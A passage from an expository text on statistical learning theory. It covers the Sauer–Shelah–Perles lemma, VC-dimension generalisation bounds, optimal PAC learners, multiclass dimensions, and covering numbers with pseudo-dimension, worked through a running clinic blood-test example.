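Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

and when m is at least d, this sum is at most (em/d)^d.

Shafer's proof uses a stronger claim, that the number of labellings a class produces on a finite set of points is at most the number of subsets it shatters, counting the empty subset. For instance, on three readings, cut-offs produce four labellings and shatter four subsets, the empty one and the three single points.

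The proof of the claim adds one point at a time. With no points, there is one labelling and one shattered subset. Now suppose the claim holds for every set of n points, and let a be one point in a set of n + 1. Each labelling the class gives the other n points occurs with either one label at a or both. The number of labellings of the full set is therefore the number of labellings of the other n points, plus the number of those that occur with both labels at a.

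By assumption, the first number is at most the number of shattered subsets that do not contain a. The second number counts the labellings that occur with both answers at a. By assumption, it is at most the number of subsets that these labellings shatter. If they shatter a subset B, the full class shatters B together with a, because each labelling of B occurs with both answers at a. The second number is therefore at most the number of shattered subsets that contain a. Adding the two bounds proves the claim.

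The lemma follows because a class of VC dimension d shatters no subset with more than d points, and the sum in the lemma is the number of subsets of m points that have d points or fewer. The shorter formula comes from multiplying the ith term of the sum by (m/d)^(d−i), which is at least 1. Extending the sum to i = m and applying the binomial theorem then bounds it by (m/d)^d (1 + d/m)^m. The last factor is at most e^d.

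A growth function therefore either equals 2^m for every m or is bounded by a polynomial of degree d. It cannot grow like 2^√m, for example. If d = 1,000, the class can produce every labelling of some set of 1,000 points, but at most about 10^2,735 of the roughly 10^60,206 possible labellings of any 200,000 points.

The lemma's sum equals the growth function for cut-offs and intervals. For half-planes the sum is too high, giving 15 labellings of four points instead of 14, and about 167 million labellings of 1,000 points instead of 999,002.

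Several people discovered the lemma for different reasons. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of their theory by July 1966 and stated the lemma without proof in a 1968 announcement. According to *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, a history on Léon Bottou's website, Norbert Sauer proved it after Paul Erdős visited Calgary and mentioned the question. Sauer's version, published in 1972, has one term fewer than Vapnik and Chervonenkis's, and Bottou reports that it is the best possible. Saharon Shelah, working in mathematical logic, published the result the same year and credited Micha Perles. Sauer passed on to Bottou a story that Perles had proved it at Shelah's request, that both men then forgot it, and that Shelah later asked Perles to prove it again.

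Putting the lemma into the VC inequality and solving for ε gives a bound in the same form as the one for finite classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H satisfies

|L̂(h) − L(h)| ≤ √( 8 (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) / m ).

Where the finite bound had ln|H|, this one has d ln(2em/d).

### How far the likeness to a logarithm goes

A class needs at least 2^d hypotheses to shatter d points, one for each labelling, so the VC dimension of a finite class H is at most log₂|H|.

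The VC dimension can be far smaller than log₂|H|. If the clinic's instrument has a scale with a million steps and the cut-off can be any of them, log₂|H| is about 20 but the VC dimension is 1. With a billion steps, the logarithm would rise to about 30 and the dimension would still be 1. Blumer and colleagues give an example where the difference changes how the sample size scales. Linear classifiers on n yes/no inputs can compute at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) different functions, so a sample size based on counting them grows with n². Their VC dimension is at most n + 1, so a sample size based on it grows in proportion to n. For n = 1,000, log₂|H| is at least 499,500 and the VC dimension is at most 1,001.

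The term that replaces ln|H| in the bound is d ln(2em/d), not the VC dimension d alone, and it grows with the sample size m while ln|H| is fixed. It can therefore be much larger than ln|H| when d is close to log₂|H|, as it is for the clinic's conjunctions of 20 findings. If 20 patients each lack exactly one finding, a different one for each patient, a conjunction can reject any group of them and accept the rest by requiring only the findings that group lacks. The class therefore shatters all 20 patients, so its VC dimension is at least 20, while log₂|H| is 31.7. With the 21,817 patients that the finite bound required in the agnostic case, d ln(2em/d) is about 174 even if d is only 20, compared with 22 for ln|H|.

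The excess comes from the lemma, which uses only d and so has to hold for the largest class with that dimension. The growth function itself never exceeds |H|, because each hypothesis produces only one labelling of a given set of points. When a class is finite and small, the plain count is the better choice, and Blumer and colleagues remark that counting is often easier as well.

The closest counterpart of ln|H| is thus ln Π(2m), the logarithm of the maximum number of ways the class can label 2m examples. Taken in base 2, this logarithm gives the number of bits needed to record which labelling a classifier produces. For the linear classifier on 200,000 points, that is at most about 9,087 bits, or roughly nine per coefficient. Each coefficient is stored in 32 bits, but most of the extra precision has no effect on the labels of that many points.

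### One parameter, infinite dimension

In the examples so far, the VC dimension has been close to the number of parameters. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) gives a counterexample, credited to E. Levin and J. S. Denker. Each classifier in the class takes a number x and answers yes when sin(ωx) is positive. The frequency ω is the only parameter, yet the class has infinite VC dimension.

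To shatter m points, place them at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on down to 10^(−m). Given any labelling, set

ω = π (1 + the sum of 10^i over every i for which the ith point should get a no).

For example, if the second of three points should get a no and the others a yes, then ω = 101π. At the three points, ωx equals 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, so the sine is positive at the first and third and negative at the second.

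The construction works because a different decimal digit of ω/π determines the sign of the sine at each point. At the jth point, the terms with i greater than j add whole turns, which do not affect the sine. The term with i = j, if present, adds half a turn, which reverses the sign. The remaining terms add up to an angle between 0 and about 0.11π, too small to change the sign again. A real number has infinitely many digits, so ω can store a labelling of any length.

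The same class cannot shatter four equally spaced points. Burges shows that any function in the class that answers yes at x and 2x and no at 3x must also answer no at 4x. The VC dimension is still infinite, because the class only needs to shatter one set of each size.

The frequency must be extremely precise for this to work. A computer that stores ω in 32 bits has at most 2³² sine rules, so their VC dimension is at most 32. This limit comes entirely from the number format, whereas linear classifiers have a finite VC dimension even with exact real coefficients.

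The number of parameters can also overstate a class's capacity. Writing each of the linear classifier's coefficients as u² − v² doubles the number of parameters and raises the rounding bound, but leaves the growth function and the VC dimension unchanged.

### The linear classifier again

For the linear classifier with d = 1,000, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, d ln(2em/d) is about 6,298. The VC inequality then limits the gap between training error and true error to

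√( 8 × (6,298 + 4.4) / 100,000 ) ≈ 0.71.

This bound is more than twice the 0.33 that came from counting 32-bit settings. It allows a classifier with no training errors to be wrong 71% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The logarithmic term fell by a factor of 3.5, from 22,181 to 6,298, but the exponent in the VC inequality is 16 times smaller, which outweighs the gain. The Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma adds little to the bound. Cover's formula gives the exact number of labellings of 200,000 points in general position, and using its logarithm, about 6,287, lowers the bound only from 0.710 to 0.709.

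Most of the loss is therefore in the constants, which Shafer notes are not tight. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* takes a different route, first bounding how well the class can fit random labels on average. The result is

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( 2d ln(em/d) / m ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ),

which limits the gap to 0.34 in the running example, though only in the direction where the true error is higher. Burges quotes a bound from a 1995 book by Vapnik that has the same form as the VC inequality's but without the factor of 8. It also works in one direction only, and it gives 0.25. With that constant, counting labellings finally does better than counting 32-bit settings.

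The constants are loose in the realizable case too. Blumer and colleagues prove that a learner that fits the data perfectly needs no more examples than the larger of

(4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε).

For the blood test with ε and δ both at 0.05, this comes to 1,284 patients, while the geometric proof needed only 60. The same paper has a direct proof for upright rectangles, using the example of learning which combinations of height and weight count as a medium build. That proof requires 351 examples, compared with 5,135 for the general formula. However, the authors saw no obvious way to extend the direct proof to circles or tilted rectangles, while the general theorem covers any class with finite VC dimension, subject to a mild technical condition.

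The VC bound is 0.71 at any precision, including exact real numbers, while the rounding bound grows with precision and passes 0.71 at about 146 bits per coefficient. At 32 bits, the rounding bound is smaller, and more data does not change that. Both bounds shrink roughly as 1/√m, but the VC bound also contains ln m. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes about 4.4 million examples with 32-bit rounding and about 39 million with the original VC inequality.

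A finer analysis removes the extra logarithm. Shafer states that for some constant c, a sample of size c(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough for uniform convergence, and that a general bound can improve only the constant. The proof uses covering numbers, which also appear in the theory of real-valued predictions. But according to the history of the lemma on Bottou's website, practical machine learning needs bounds that account for the particular data and algorithm.

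## Under what conditions does a finite VC dimension guarantee generalisation?

For yes/no rules, a finite VC dimension is not only sufficient for learning, as the VC inequality shows, but also necessary. If a class has infinite VC dimension, no algorithm can PAC learn it, even when some hypothesis in the class is perfect. *Understanding Machine Learning* calls the combined result the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. It states that for a class H of yes/no rules, the following are equivalent:

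- H has finite VC dimension.
- H has uniform convergence.
- Every empirical risk minimiser is an agnostic PAC learner for H.
- H is agnostic PAC learnable.
- H is PAC learnable.

Shafer proves the equivalence by showing that each statement implies the next and the last implies the first. The first step follows from the VC inequality, and the second from the argument about gaps of ε/2. The third is immediate. The fourth holds because the agnostic guarantee reduces to the realizable one when the best hypothesis has zero error. Only the last step, from PAC learnability back to finite VC dimension, needs a new proof.

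Uniform convergence gives the agnostic guarantee and also keeps the training error of the chosen hypothesis close to its true error, which PAC learning does not require. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) calls this additional guarantee "wysiwyg" ("what you see is what you get").

### No learner succeeds on a shattered set

Suppose H shatters a set of 2m points and the learner gets m examples. Let the distribution D be uniform over these points, and fix each point's label with a separate fair coin toss. Since H shatters the set, some hypothesis in H matches every label, so the problem is realizable whatever the labels are.

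The examples cover at most m of the 2m points, so a new case has at least a 50% chance of landing on a point the learner has not seen. The coin for that point is independent of the sample, so whatever method the learner uses, its answer there is wrong half the time. Averaged over coins and samples, the learner's error is therefore at least 1/4.

If the learner's expected error, averaged over all labellings, is at least 1/4, then it is at least 1/4 for some fixed labelling. For that labelling, the learner's expected accuracy is at most 3/4. By Markov's inequality, its accuracy reaches 7/8 with probability at most (3/4)/(7/8) = 6/7, so its true error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

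By Sutherland's version of the no-free-lunch theorem, a class of infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable. Such a class shatters a set of 2m points for every m, so no sample size can guarantee an error of at most 1/8 with a failure probability below 1/7. Examples include convex regions of the plane and the one-parameter sine rules.

The hard distribution depends on the learner and on m, and Sutherland notes that there need not be any single distribution on which a learner keeps failing as m grows. Skalse adds that some classes are learnable when the inputs have a uniform distribution but not in general. Convex regions are one such class. If the points are spread evenly over a square, a polygon with a moderate number of corners can closely approximate any convex region. Under this distribution, the points on a circle that made the VC dimension infinite have probability zero.

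### How many examples are necessary

For a class of finite VC dimension d, the same argument shows that d/2 examples are too few, so the linear classifier with 1,000 coefficients needs more than 500. To get a lower bound for larger samples, Sutherland places nearly all the probability on one of d shattered points and divides the remainder, (d − 1)/(4m), equally among the others. A sample of m examples then contains, on average, only (d − 1)/4 draws of these rare points. When the sample misses at least half of them, the learner has to guess the labels of the missing points. For every learner, some realizable distribution of this kind gives an error above (d − 1)/(32m) with probability above 1%.

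In the agnostic case the labels can be noisy. Suppose the label at each of the d points is slightly biased towards yes or no. Finding the direction of a bias of size γ takes about 1/γ² samples of that point, and each point gets only about m/d of the m samples. The learner therefore cannot detect biases much smaller than √(d/m). Sutherland quotes a precise version of this result. For every learner there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, its error exceeds the best in the class by at least √(d/(320m)).

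For the linear classifier with m = 100,000, these lower bounds are 0.03% in the realizable case and 0.56 percentage points in the agnostic one. They are far below the upper bounds of 0.25 to 0.71 on the gap between training error and true error, but most of the difference is in the constants. Up to constant factors, the number of examples necessary and sufficient for learning is

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε in the realizable case, and (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² in the agnostic case.

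The VC dimension thus replaces the ln|H| term in the sample sizes for finite classes. The ln(1/δ) term is unavoidable even for tiny classes. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) quotes a lower bound of ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples. For the blood test with ε and δ both at 0.05, this is 57 patients, compared with the 60 required by the geometric proof.

The 1/ε² can arise even without label noise. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where every input has one fixed label but no hypothesis in the class gets all of them right. If hypotheses in the class can disagree on arbitrarily many points, the learner still needs at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² examples, because it cannot tell a complicated fixed labelling from coin tosses when each point is rare. This lower bound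 applies to linear classifiers with real-valued inputs. If any two hypotheses disagree on at most K points, memorising labels helps, and the requirement falls to roughly K^(1/3)/ε, leaving out logarithms and the dependence on d and δ.

### Removing the last logarithm

In the agnostic case, empirical risk minimisation achieves the optimal order. In the realizable case its guarantee has an extra logarithm. Hanneke states the classical bound as follows: with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H that fits all m examples has a true error of at most

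(2/m) ( d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ) ).

For the linear classifier this is 18%. The corresponding sample size is of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Some empirical risk minimisers do need the extra examples. Suppose every patient carries one of 1,000 equally common gene variants, all of them harmless, and each rule in the class labels at most ten variants harmful. The VC dimension is 10. An empirical risk minimiser could label as harmful ten variants that do not appear in its records. It would make no training errors but would misdiagnose 1% of new patients. It can do this until fewer than ten variants are missing from the records, which takes about 4,600 patients, or (d/ε) ln(1/ε) with d = 10 and ε = 0.01. Another empirical risk minimiser, which labels a variant harmful only after seeing it in a sick patient, makes no mistakes here.

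Choosing a better minimiser does not solve the problem in general. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) notes that a single minimiser provably cannot achieve the optimal bound on expected error. Hanneke removed the logarithm by letting many classifiers vote, building on an idea of Hans Simon. Suppose one classifier is wrong about a region that holds 10% of patients. A second classifier, trained on independent data, has about a tenth of its examples in that region and fits all of them, so it is unlikely to be wrong about much of the same region. This helps because a majority vote is wrong only where many classifiers are wrong together.

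Hanneke's algorithm divides the data into four parts. It then calls itself three times on the first part, each time adding a different pair of the other three parts to the training data. With 65,536 examples, this produces 6,561 classifiers. Kasper Green Larsen proved in 2023 that bagging, an older and simpler method, is also optimal. In bagging, each classifier trains on a random resample of the data. According to *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025), 18 ln(2m/δ) resamples are enough, or about 266 for the same data with δ = 0.05.

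Aden-Ali and colleagues conjectured that three classifiers suffice, each trained on a third of the data. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved this in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*. The majority vote is wrong about a patient only if at least two of the three classifiers are, so the proof bounds the probability of the region where two independently trained classifiers both err, and shows that it is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

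"Optimal" here ignores constant factors, which can be very large. Hanneke's bound on the error is 1800(d + ln(18/δ))/(m + 1), which is about 18 for the running example, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. It is smaller than the classical bound only when m/d is a number with at least about 270 digits. The constant in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem is ten million.

The one-inclusion graph algorithm, a different kind of learner, has much better constants. It lists every labelling that H produces on the m training points and the new point together. It links two labellings if they differ at exactly one point, and gives each link a direction. To label the new point, it finds the labellings that agree with all m known labels. If there are two, they are linked, and the algorithm chooses the one the link points to.

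*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) recounts that, for a class of VC dimension d, the links can always be directed so that at most d lead away from any labelling. So if we hid each of the m + 1 labels in turn, the algorithm would guess at most d of them wrongly. The new point is equally likely to be any of the m + 1, so the expected error is at most d/(m + 1), which is 1% for the linear classifier.

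This guarantee is an average over samples, so the error can be higher on an unlucky sample. A majority vote over such predictors, trained on longer and longer stretches of the data, gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. For yes/no rules, the sufficient sample size given in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) is 9.64(d + ln(2/δ))/ε. In the running example, this limits the error to 9.7%, about half the classical bound. But the algorithm may have to handle a huge list of labellings, and its predictions need not correspond to any linear classifier.

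Most real problems lie between the two cases, with a best hypothesis whose error L* is small but not zero. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose error exceeds L* by at most a constant times

√( L*(d + ln(1/δ)) / m ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / m.

No learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Only the second term remains when L* is zero, and the first dominates when L* is large. The known bound for empirical risk minimisation is worse by a factor of √ln(1/L*) in the first term and ln(m/d) in the second, but only in the parts that involve d. For L* = 1%, the first factor is about 2.1.

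### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem holds for every distribution, but it still assumes something about how the data arise. Shafer (2021), in *Agnostic PAC, Uniform Convergence and the VC Dimension*, remarks that even agnostic learning is not completely agnostic, because the same distribution has to generate the sample and determine the loss.

The examples must be independent. Suppose a rule misdiagnoses 12% of patients, and the clinic's m records all come from repeat visits by one randomly chosen patient whose reading is the same each time. The training error is then 0 with probability 88%, however large m is. Real dependence is usually milder, but a thousand records from a hundred patients can still contain much less information than one record from each of a thousand patients.

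The guarantee applies only if new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. In the blood test, the chosen cut-off can lie slightly above the true one. If the clinic sends its rule to a hospital where every patient has a reading between the two cut-offs, the rule misses all of them, even though its true error under the original distribution is at most ε.

The learner has to fix the class before seeing the data. If the clinic looks at its records and then chooses a class containing only the rule that memorises them, the VC dimension is 0 but the bound does not apply. The same mistake is harder to spot when an analyst tries several sets of input features and reports the VC dimension of the class built on the last set.

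The loss must be bounded, as it is when each answer is scored right or wrong. A treatment rule might cause no loss for most patients but a loss of a billion dollars for one in a million. Its expected loss would be $1,000 per patient, but the average loss in 10,000 records would have a 99% chance of being zero. Hoeffding's inequality does not help here, because its bound depends on the range of the losses.

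The final condition, measurability, is technical. The continuum hypothesis is a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. If it holds, we can order the numbers between 0 and 1 so that each has only countably many predecessors. Let H contain the rule that returns yes for every number and, for each number, the rule that returns yes only for its predecessors. For any two of these rules, one returns yes wherever the other does, so H cannot shatter two points and has VC dimension 1.

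Suppose that readings are uniform between 0 and 1 and that everyone is ill. For any sample, some number comes after all m readings in the new order, and the corresponding rule makes no training errors. But that rule predicts illness for only countably many readings, which together have probability zero, so its true error is 100%. The VC proof fails at the ghost-sample step because an event comparing the training and ghost samples has no well-defined probability.

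Gupta (2026), in *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, checked the fundamental theorem in the proof language Lean and weakened this condition. An earlier proof required the event to be a Borel set, one built from intervals by countably many simple operations. Gupta showed that the event only has to match a Borel set up to a difference of probability zero, and constructed a class that meets this weaker condition but not the earlier one. Linear classifiers and ordinary neural networks satisfy the condition.

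### Enough data, too much computation

The theorem does not bound the time needed to find a good hypothesis. If some linear classifier fits all the data, linear programming finds one efficiently. If none does, finding the one with the fewest training errors is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in the worst case. The VC dimension is the same in both cases. For some other classes, under common cryptographic assumptions, finding a good hypothesis is infeasible even when one fits all the data.

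Hanneke shows that if an efficient algorithm can fit the data, the optimal voting learner is efficient too. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* reduces the training time to nearly linear in the sample size m when the other quantities are fixed.

Hardness results of this kind also concern the worst case. In a 2024 paper that Sutherland discusses, van Rooij and colleagues argued from computational intractability that human-level AI is not achievable in the foreseeable future. Their theorem implies, under a standard assumption, that no polynomial-time learner can beat guessing on every realizable distribution for a sufficiently rich class. Sutherland objects that human-like behaviour is one particular distribution, and the theorem does not rule out a machine learning it efficiently.

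### Learning with an infinite dimension

Suppose the clinic is willing to consider any finite number of intervals of readings that indicate disease. The class of all such rules has infinite VC dimension, but it is the union of the classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, where Hₛ allows up to s intervals and has VC dimension 2s. Structural risk minimisation (SRM) divides the failure probability among these classes, just as the weighted union bound divides it among single hypotheses. If Hₛ has weight w(s), and the weights add up to at most 1, the VC inequality shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in every Hₛ satisfies

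L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( 8 (2s ln(em/s) + ln(4/δ) + ln(1/w(s))) / m ).

The learner chooses the hypothesis with the lowest bound instead of the lowest training error. Take m = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and w(s) = 1/(s(s + 1)), and suppose the best training errors are 30% with one interval, 8% with three and 5% with fifty. The bounds are 35%, 16% and 31%, so SRM chooses three intervals. The weight has little effect, and for fifty intervals it contributes 7.8 of the 872 inside the inner brackets.

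This guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because it is only nonuniform, meaning that the number of examples needed depends on how many intervals a good rule has. *Understanding Machine Learning* proves that a class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension.

SRM does badly if the only accurate hypotheses are in a class with a tiny weight. Pour and Ben-David (2025), in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, replace the weights with a count. They treat two classes in a collection as equivalent on a set of points if both produce the same labellings of it and of all its subsets. Let τ(m) be the largest number of non-equivalent classes on any m points. Their learner's error then exceeds the lowest error in any class of VC dimension d by at most a constant times

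√( ((d + ln τ(2m)) ln² m + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

The penalty ln τ(2m) is the same for every class, so a bad guess doesn't put any class at a disadvantage. τ is 1 when the collection has only one class, and it is the growth function when every hypothesis is its own class.

The learner trains on subsets of the records and tests the resulting rules on the records left out. Pour and Ben-David give a collection on which their learner's error tends to zero, while standard SRM, whatever its weights, returns a rule with 50% error on some distribution at each sample size. This improvement does not hold for every collection. Exactly m of the classes Hₛ are non-equivalent on 2m points, so with 100,000 patients ln τ(2m) is 11.5. The SRM weights above contribute a smaller term than this for up to about 316 intervals, and the new bound also has the factor of ln² m. For some collections, τ is 2^m although plain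 empirical risk minimisation over their union works well.

The guarantee can also depend on the distribution. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) studies how fast the error can shrink on each distribution when the constants may differ between distributions. In this setting, empirical risk minimisation can be much slower than another learner. For one class in the paper, some learner's error falls exponentially on every distribution, but the error of a badly chosen empirical risk minimiser can fall arbitrarily slowly.

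### Learning without uniform convergence

Outside yes/no classification, a problem can be learnable without uniform convergence. In a trivial case, one hypothesis has a lower loss than all the others on every possible example, so the learner can choose it without any data, even if uniform convergence fails for the others. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) describes how Vapnik excluded such cases with a stricter definition of success, under which empirical risk minimisation works only if a one-sided form of uniform convergence holds. This result seemed to show that non-trivial learning requires uniform convergence.

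But other learners can succeed where empirical risk minimisation fails. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) credits Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues with showing this in 2010 for stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss is a convex function of the parameters. For example, suppose each hypothesis is an infinite list of numbers whose squares add up to at most 1. Each training example selects positions in the list by coin tosses, and the loss is the square root of the sum of the squares at those positions. The list of zeros is best, with a loss of 0. Any finite sample leaves some position unselected, and a list with 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere has a training error of 0 but a true error of 1/2.

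A learner can avoid this problem by adding to the training error a small penalty for large numbers. Replacing one training example then barely changes the hypothesis the learner chooses. This stability keeps the chosen hypothesis's training error close to its true error, even though the two errors differ greatly for other hypotheses in the class.

Classification with infinitely many labels is different, because one learner with no training errors can generalise while another fails. Suppose there is a hidden list of patients. Each patient on it is labelled with the entire list, and everyone else is labelled "not listed". One learner predicts "not listed" for everyone until its sample includes a listed patient, whose label then gives the correct answer for everyone. As in the blood test, ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. Another learner that has seen only "not listed" could predict that everyone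 outside its sample is on the list. It also has no training errors, but if the list is empty, it is wrong about almost everyone.

*A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022) identified the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension as the quantity that replaces VC dimension here. It is the largest number of points on which the class contains a pseudo-cube. A pseudo-cube is a finite set of labellings in which, for each labelling and each point, some other labelling differs from it only at that point. With two labels, a pseudo-cube must contain every possible labelling, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

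The Natarajan dimension, an older candidate, is the size of the largest set of points for which we can choose two labels per point and find a hypothesis in the class for every combination of them. A finite Natarajan dimension does not guarantee learnability, because some classes with Natarajan dimension 1 are unlearnable, as *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) reports. Pabbaraju showed that the optimal sample size in the realizable case is of order (DS dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε. In the agnostic case, up to logarithmic factors, the optimal sample size includes the DS dimension divided by ε and the Natarajan dimension divided by ε², so the Natarajan dimension matters more when ε is small.

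No quantity defined, as VC dimension is, by the behaviour of a class on finite sets of points can characterise learnability for all problems of a still more general kind. This follows from a problem that Shai Ben-David, Shay Moran and three co-authors studied in 2019. A learner sees independent draws from an unknown distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1, concentrated on finitely many of them, and must name a finite set of numbers that has nearly all the probability. If the continuum hypothesis holds, the ordering used in the measurability example makes this possible. But the standard axioms of mathematics are also consistent with there being no such learner, so whether the problem is learnable cannot be proved or disproved from them.

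## What takes the place of the count for real-valued predictions?

Suppose the clinic wants to predict how severe a patient's illness will become, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis h now gives each patient a number, and the loss is the distance |h(x) − y| between the prediction and the true severity. The VC inequality relies on the fact that m patients have at most 2^m labellings, but real-valued predictions have no such limit. Even constant rules, which predict the same number for every patient, give infinitely many possible predictions for a single patient.

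### Counting at a resolution

Rules that predict 0.500 and 0.501 for everyone have almost the same loss on any patient, so one can stand in for the other. For real-valued predictions, the covering number N(ε) therefore replaces the count. It is the fewest functions needed so that every function in the class lies within ε of one of them. The distance between two functions is the average absolute difference between their predictions on a given set of records, though some results use the largest difference instead. For constant rules with predictions between 0 and 1, N(0.05) is 10, and the constants 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95 form such a set.

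If the distance between two functions is their largest difference on the records, two yes/no rules that label the records differently are 1 apart. A fine enough cover then needs a separate function for every labelling. The growth function is therefore a special case of a covering number, as Anthony and Bartlett point out in *Neural Network Learning* (2009).

Proofs often bound the packing number M(ε) instead. This is the largest number of functions in the class that all lie more than ε apart from one another. The two quantities are related by

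M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

The right-hand inequality holds because a largest packing is also a cover. If some function were more than ε from all its members, adding that function would make a larger packing. The left-hand inequality holds because no function can lie within ε of two functions that are more than 2ε apart. Packing numbers are usually easier to bound, but switching between the two can lose a factor of two in resolution.

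With covers, the ghost-sample proof needs only small changes. Hold the 2m records fixed and choose a cover with resolution ε/8. However the coins fall, a hypothesis and its representative in the cover have values of L̂ − L̂′ that differ by at most ε/4. If some hypothesis shows a difference of at least ε/2 between the two samples, its representative therefore shows one of at least ε/4. For any single representative, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of this by 2 exp(−mε²/32). The union bound over the cover then gives

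P( some h in H has |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4 N(ε/8) exp(−mε²/32),

where N(ε/8) is the largest covering number on any 2m records.

### The region under a graph

We still need to bound the covering number, and VC dimension can help if we first turn each real-valued function h into a yes/no rule. The rule takes a point (x, t), where t is a height, and outputs yes if the point lies below the graph of h, meaning t < h(x), and no otherwise. The pseudo-dimension of a class of functions is the VC dimension of the corresponding class of rules. UC San Diego's *MATH 281C* lecture notes call it the VC subgraph dimension.

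A class of real-valued functions has pseudo-dimension at least n if we can choose n inputs, and a level for each, so that the functions in the class produce every possible pattern of values above and below those levels. The class of constant functions has pseudo-dimension 1, because no constant can be above the higher of two levels and below the lower one.

Polynomials of degree 9 have ten coefficients, and their pseudo-dimension is 10. It is at least 10 because a polynomial of degree 9 can pass through any ten values at ten different inputs. It is at most 10 by much the same argument as for linear classifiers. For any 11 inputs, there are weights, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the values zero for every polynomial. If we subtract a fixed level from the value at each input, the weighted sum is still the same for every polynomial, so no polynomial can produce a pattern of "above"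 and "below" that would give the sum a different sign.

The same argument works for any vector space of functions. If the class consists of all linear combinations of k linearly independent functions, its pseudo-dimension is exactly k. Linear functions with 1,000 coefficients therefore have a pseudo-dimension of 1,000.

### From the dimension to the number of examples

David Pollard used the pseudo-dimension d to bound packing numbers. His argument starts with K functions with values between 0 and 1, any two of which differ by more than ε on average. If we pick a record at random and a height t at random between 0 and 1, the chance that this point falls between the graphs of any two given functions is more than ε. The chance that n such points all miss the space between those two graphs is therefore less than e^(−εn).

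There are fewer than K²/2 pairs of functions. If we draw n = 2 ln K/ε points at random, the expected number of pairs that no point separates is below one half, so some choice of n points separates every pair. These points fall in or out of the regions under the K graphs in K different ways, so K is at most (en/d)^d by the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma. Since n grows only with the logarithm of K, K is at most about (1/ε)^d, ignoring constants and a further logarithm.

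David Haussler later removed the further logarithm, bounding the packing number by e(d + 1)(2e/ε)^d. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore at most about d ln(1/ε), plus a constant multiple of d. Putting Haussler's bound into the inequality for covers and setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

m = (32/ε²) ( d ln(16e/ε) + ln(4e(d + 1)/δ) ),

which is of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε². For a finite class, the corresponding number was (ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²). The term d ln(16e/ε) stands where ln|H| stood, because the union bound is now over the functions in the cover. Srebro, Alon and Jaakkola (2004), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Collaborative Prediction with Low-Rank Matrices*, quote a bound of the same form, with 32e in place of 16e, for losses that always rise or always fall as the prediction increases.

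To apply this to polynomials, the clinic must keep the loss bounded, so it replaces predictions below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1. Anthony and Bartlett show that a non-decreasing adjustment like this cannot raise the pseudo-dimension. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula requires about 966,000 patients for polynomials of degree 9. The bound from counting polynomials with ten 32-bit coefficients requires only about 45,100. As with yes/no rules, the general argument has much worse constants than counting. For linear functions with 1,000 coefficients and 100,000 examples, it limits the gap to 1.09, which is vacuous because the loss never exceeds 1.

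Haussler's bound also applies to yes/no classes, where d is the VC dimension and the distance between two rules is the share of records on which they disagree. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, write it as (C/ε)^d for a constant C. Unlike the number of labellings, this bound does not grow with m. For the linear classifier with 1,000 coefficients, the logarithm of the number of labellings of 200,000 points is at most 6,298, while the logarithm of the covering number at a resolution of ε = 0.05 is at most 4,697 for any number of points.

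Theorists also use covers to remove the extra logarithm from the sample size for yes/no rules. The technique, called chaining, uses a series of covers, each twice as fine as the one before. It moves from a function's representative in a coarse cover to its representatives in finer ones, and bounds the error of each step separately. Finer covers contain more functions, but the steps between them are smaller. At resolution 2^(−k), the logarithm of the number of possible steps is proportional to dk, and the error is of order 2^(−k) √(dk/m). These errors add up to a constant times √(d/m). The UC San Diego notes carry out the calculation for real-valued classes, so ln(1/ε) is unnecessary there too.

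### Variation too small to matter

Suppose the clinic assumes only that severity never falls as the reading rises. Its hypotheses are then all the non-decreasing functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1], and their pseudo-dimension is infinite. For any number of readings, we can choose levels that rise with the reading. A non-decreasing function can then pass slightly above or below each level, in any pattern, as long as these deviations are small compared with the distance between levels.

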